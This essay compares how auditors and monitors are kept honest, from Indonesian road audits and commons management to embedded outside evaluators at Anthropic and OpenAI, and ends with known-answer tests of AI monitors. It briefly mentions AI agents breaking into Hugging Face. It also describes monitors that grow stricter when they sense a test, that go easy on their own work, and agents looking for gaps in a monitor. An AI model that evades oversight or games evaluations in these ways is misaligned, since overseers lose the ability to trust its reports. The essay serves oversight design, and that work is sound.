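In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than its usual annual budget. Normally, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages received their grants but before work began, the researchers told a random selection of them that an audit was certain.

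To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. The team also built test roads to see how much material is lost during honest construction, and adjusted the measure for that loss.

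On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the savings more than justified the cost of the audits. But nearly 20% of spending was still unaccounted for in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure, which seldom prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, perhaps because auditors were less likely to object to a relative on the payroll than to missing materials.

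Olken also tried to get more villagers to check the projects themselves. Officials had to explain their spending at public meetings, which usually drew only 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite. In some villages, the researchers distributed hundreds of invitations, and attendance rose by about 40%. In others, they added anonymous comment forms and had the comments summarised at the meeting. Neither measure had a clear effect on total missing spending.

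The invitations did reduce missing wages. A labourer can easily notice that he never received the pay recorded next to his name, and he gains by complaining. If gravel is missing, the whole village gets a slightly worse road, and each villager can leave the complaint to someone else. Materials made up about three-quarters of the spending, so the effect on wages hardly changed the total amount missing. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because village leaders could not then give most of them to their own supporters.

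*Monitoring Corruption*, a later analysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), makes participation look more useful. It splits the same villages by whether they expected an audit. Participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages that didn't expect one, but had no effect in those that did. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that villagers put in less effort when they can rely on the government's auditors. A principal who adds official audits may therefore lose some of the checking that residents were doing for free.

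A Brazilian experiment tested a smaller increase in audits. The federal government already chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, so local officials could not arrange to be left out. In a study published in 2018, the economists Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig compared municipalities where the annual chance of an audit had temporarily risen by about 20 percentage points with others where it had not. The share of local purchasing decisions with irregularities was about 15 percentage points lower in the municipalities with the higher risk. They found no improvement in residents' satisfaction with local health care, or in how well officials followed the rules of a national welfare programme. Auditors can inspect contracts and invoices, but a nurse's poor treatment of patients may leave no paperwork.

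### Monitors who answer to resource users

The auditors in Java and Brazil reported to a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified several features that the lasting ones shared, including monitors who were resource users themselves or accountable to those users.

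Such monitors have a direct reason to catch violations. In some of the irrigation systems Ostrom describes, farmers take water in turn. The farmer who is waiting loses water if the previous turn ends late, so he watches for when it should end. To bribe him, his neighbour would have to pay more than the lost water was worth. A salaried inspector loses nothing when a boat lands an illegal catch, so a box of fish may be enough as a bribe.

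In some of Ostrom's cases, monitors profited from the violations they caught. The men who patrolled the common land in some Japanese villages could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. Everyone knew about the custom, and the patrols were accountable to the people who paid. The forest patrollers in Tanzania also kept fines, but in a village where people know one another's business, a patrol that let violations continue for the income would have to explain itself to the neighbours who were losing wood.

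Ostrom chose systems that had survived, so her cases cannot show whether other communities would benefit from copying them. Tara Slough and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with coordinated experiments in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They introduced community monitoring of water or forests in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 kept up regular monitoring over the year. On average, people in the 400 communities used the shared resource somewhat less than people in the others, knew more about its condition and were more satisfied with how it was managed.

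The gains were modest, and the experiments measured resource use, not bribery. They also do not remove the loyalty problem that village enforcers in Zanzibar faced.

One argument for independent forest monitoring is that an outside organisation has no neighbours to protect. A government lets an outside group investigate how well its forest officials enforce the law. The group goes into the forest, documents illegal logging and the official response to it, and publishes its findings. Cambodia, Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Honduras and Nicaragua have used such monitors.

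Foreign donors, including the European Union and the British government, have paid for much of this work, so the logging companies and forest officials under investigation do not control the monitor's income. But the monitor still needs the host government's permission to work, and may soften a report to keep it. Cambodia's government ended Global Witness's role as official monitor in 2003 after a dispute over the campaign group's criticism. Donors also have an interest in favorable findings, because a project is easier to keep funding when its monitor finds steady improvement than when it finds none.

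### Who audits the last auditor

Each of these schemes adds another person who could take a bribe. Hiring a third auditor to check the second only moves the problem up one level. If nobody checks the auditor at the top, that auditor risks nothing by taking a bribe and will accept a small one. The auditor below can then bribe the top one cheaply and sell a clean report to the inspector, who can sell one to the skipper.

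In Gujarat, the college engineers were the last check. They never worked as auditors for the plants in the study, so they had no clients to lose there, and they sent their readings straight to the researchers. Plants did not know when the engineers would come, which made it hard to arrange a bribe in advance. These arrangements made corruption less likely but did not rule it out.

The economist David Rahman proposed a way to test a monitor without trusting another one. As Duflo and colleagues describe his 2012 paper, the principal changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports the change. For example, a fisheries department could send an employee to the pier, posing as a skipper, with a box of undersized fish. Because the department knows what is in the box, it can judge the inspector's report without a second opinion. It should also send legal catches, or it would reward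 an inspector who invents offences.

Known-answer tests are good at finding monitors who do little work, but much worse at finding those who are corrupt only with people they trust. An inspector who ignores half of all violations has only about a 3% chance of reporting five planted violations in a row. One who ignores a tenth has a 59% chance, and it would take 44 planted violations to bring that below 1%. An inspector who takes bribes only from old schoolfriends would pass every test that a stranger brought him.

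The researchers in Gujarat could detect false reports without planting test cases because pollution naturally varies from one factory to the next. An auditor who always reports a figure just below the limit will soon disagree with the back-checks.

Publication can also end the chain if readers can check the report and are harmed when it is false. In the villages Olken studied, the auditors read their findings aloud at an open meeting. Villagers had walked on the road, and some had helped build it, so they could judge whether the findings were plausible. Officials who had stolen money could face their neighbours' anger even when no prosecutor pursued them. Readers are much less able to check a report that publishes its conclusion without the evidence.

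### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic compared the team's six members to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The team has company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian report on the agreement (Sizov, 2026).

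Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand that METR remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may then tell the public whether it considers the removals justified.

METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out under broader terms that let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. The report examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and did so.

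Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR therefore depends on Anthropic for access but not for fees, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on fees from the plants.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encourages such behaviour and whether OpenAI would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's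 largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of Apollo's work an essential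 part of the agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its November report, only free use of models | OpenAI supplies the tools and computation for Apollo's tests |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in set categories; any non-public information in the November report | OpenAI, for confidential information |
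| Who may delay | Anthropic has no veto; METR published a week after its work there ended | OpenAI may request a delay |

The largest difference from the Gujarat reform, shown in the first row, is that both companies chose their evaluators, whereas a plant in the new system had to accept whichever auditor it was assigned. A company that can choose its evaluator can also refuse one. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic says it still works with the British government's AI Security Institute.

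The assessors also have different levels of access inside OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal chat. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Employees may be reluctant to make contact on those terms, particularly because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

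### Can a company's guest be independent?

The arrangement at Anthropic has already brought out information that the company had not published. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Readers of that public version had no reason to think the factor was so close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same document, which METR could read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

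METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An auditor who wanted only to please the client would probably have left out the second point.

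However, outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions. In November, the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Publishing the report therefore does not end the chain, as publication did in the Javanese villages, where people could look at the road themselves.

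Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the arrangement itself, for reasons similar to those seen in the harbours. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job. The November report took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator's examiners, so the comparison with banking fits the desks and laptops better than it fits the authority of the people using them.

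METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the worry about social ties, but one case cannot show how METR would act if a harsher finding put its access at risk. Evaluators also depend on what the company shows them. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's staff acknowledged that they had to take many of the company's answers in good faith, and that their methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

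Supporters of embedded evaluators reply that testing only finished models is worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release would have come too late. Developers use new models internally long before they sell them. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs. Apollo offers embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but that does not weaken its argument about timing.

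There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic notes. Its criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may not want its findings to frighten customers.

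Following the Gujarat reform, AI developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign evaluators at random, and a second team could repeat a sample of the evaluators' work from the raw data. Evaluators would then have little to gain from a reputation for leniency.

This would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms wanted the work and any of them could measure waste water. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Random assignment among so few would still pair the same evaluators and developers repeatedly. Developers would also have to show commercial secrets to evaluators they had not chosen, and a second team would double the number of outsiders who know those secrets. A public body could require security checks and temporarily bar evaluators from joining a developer's competitors,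 but those rules would leave even fewer evaluators.

### Testing an AI monitor with known answers

Known-answer tests are much easier to run on an AI monitor than on a fisheries inspector. Each planted catch requires a boat, a believable skipper and a trip to the harbour, and inspectors soon hear about the tests. A developer can give a copy of the monitor thousands of past actions, some harmless and some with planted breaches, and get all the verdicts within hours. If the monitor detects all 300 of 300 independent planted breaches, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of breaches of that kind.

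The developer can also show the monitor the same case twice with one detail changed, such as whose work it appears to be. This doesn't work with a human inspector, who would remember the first case. The results for one copy of the monitor apply to the others, as long as they have the same instructions and memory. The developer can repeat the test after each update.

The test's answers must come from a source the monitor's developer cannot influence. A developer who writes the test can choose cases its monitor handles well, or train the monitor on them until the score is no longer informative. An outside evaluator could keep a secret set of cases and replace them regularly, at far less cost than stationing a team in the company.

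Even a secret test set covers only breaches that somebody has thought of, so an agent searching for a way past the monitor may find one that is not in the set. The monitor may also recognise the test. Apollo lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, among the reasons why testing finished models is insufficient. If a monitor is stricter when it suspects a test, its results would overstate how strict it usually is. Mixing planted cases into the monitor's ordinary work would make them harder to spot.

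A fresh copy may also behave differently from the monitor in use. New agents in Cahyono's reviewing game would have passed a test, but many soon broke the rule. To catch this change, the evaluator has to test copies that carry the monitor's accumulated memory. Khullar and colleagues found that planted cases written by other models can also hide a monitor's leniency towards its own work.

Rerunning the monitor also doesn't show how the company uses it. Even if the monitor catches every planted breach, the company could set the blocking threshold so high that most real breaches get through, ignore the alerts, or run some of its agents without a monitor. To find that out, an evaluator needs access to the company's records and staff, not just a copy of the model.
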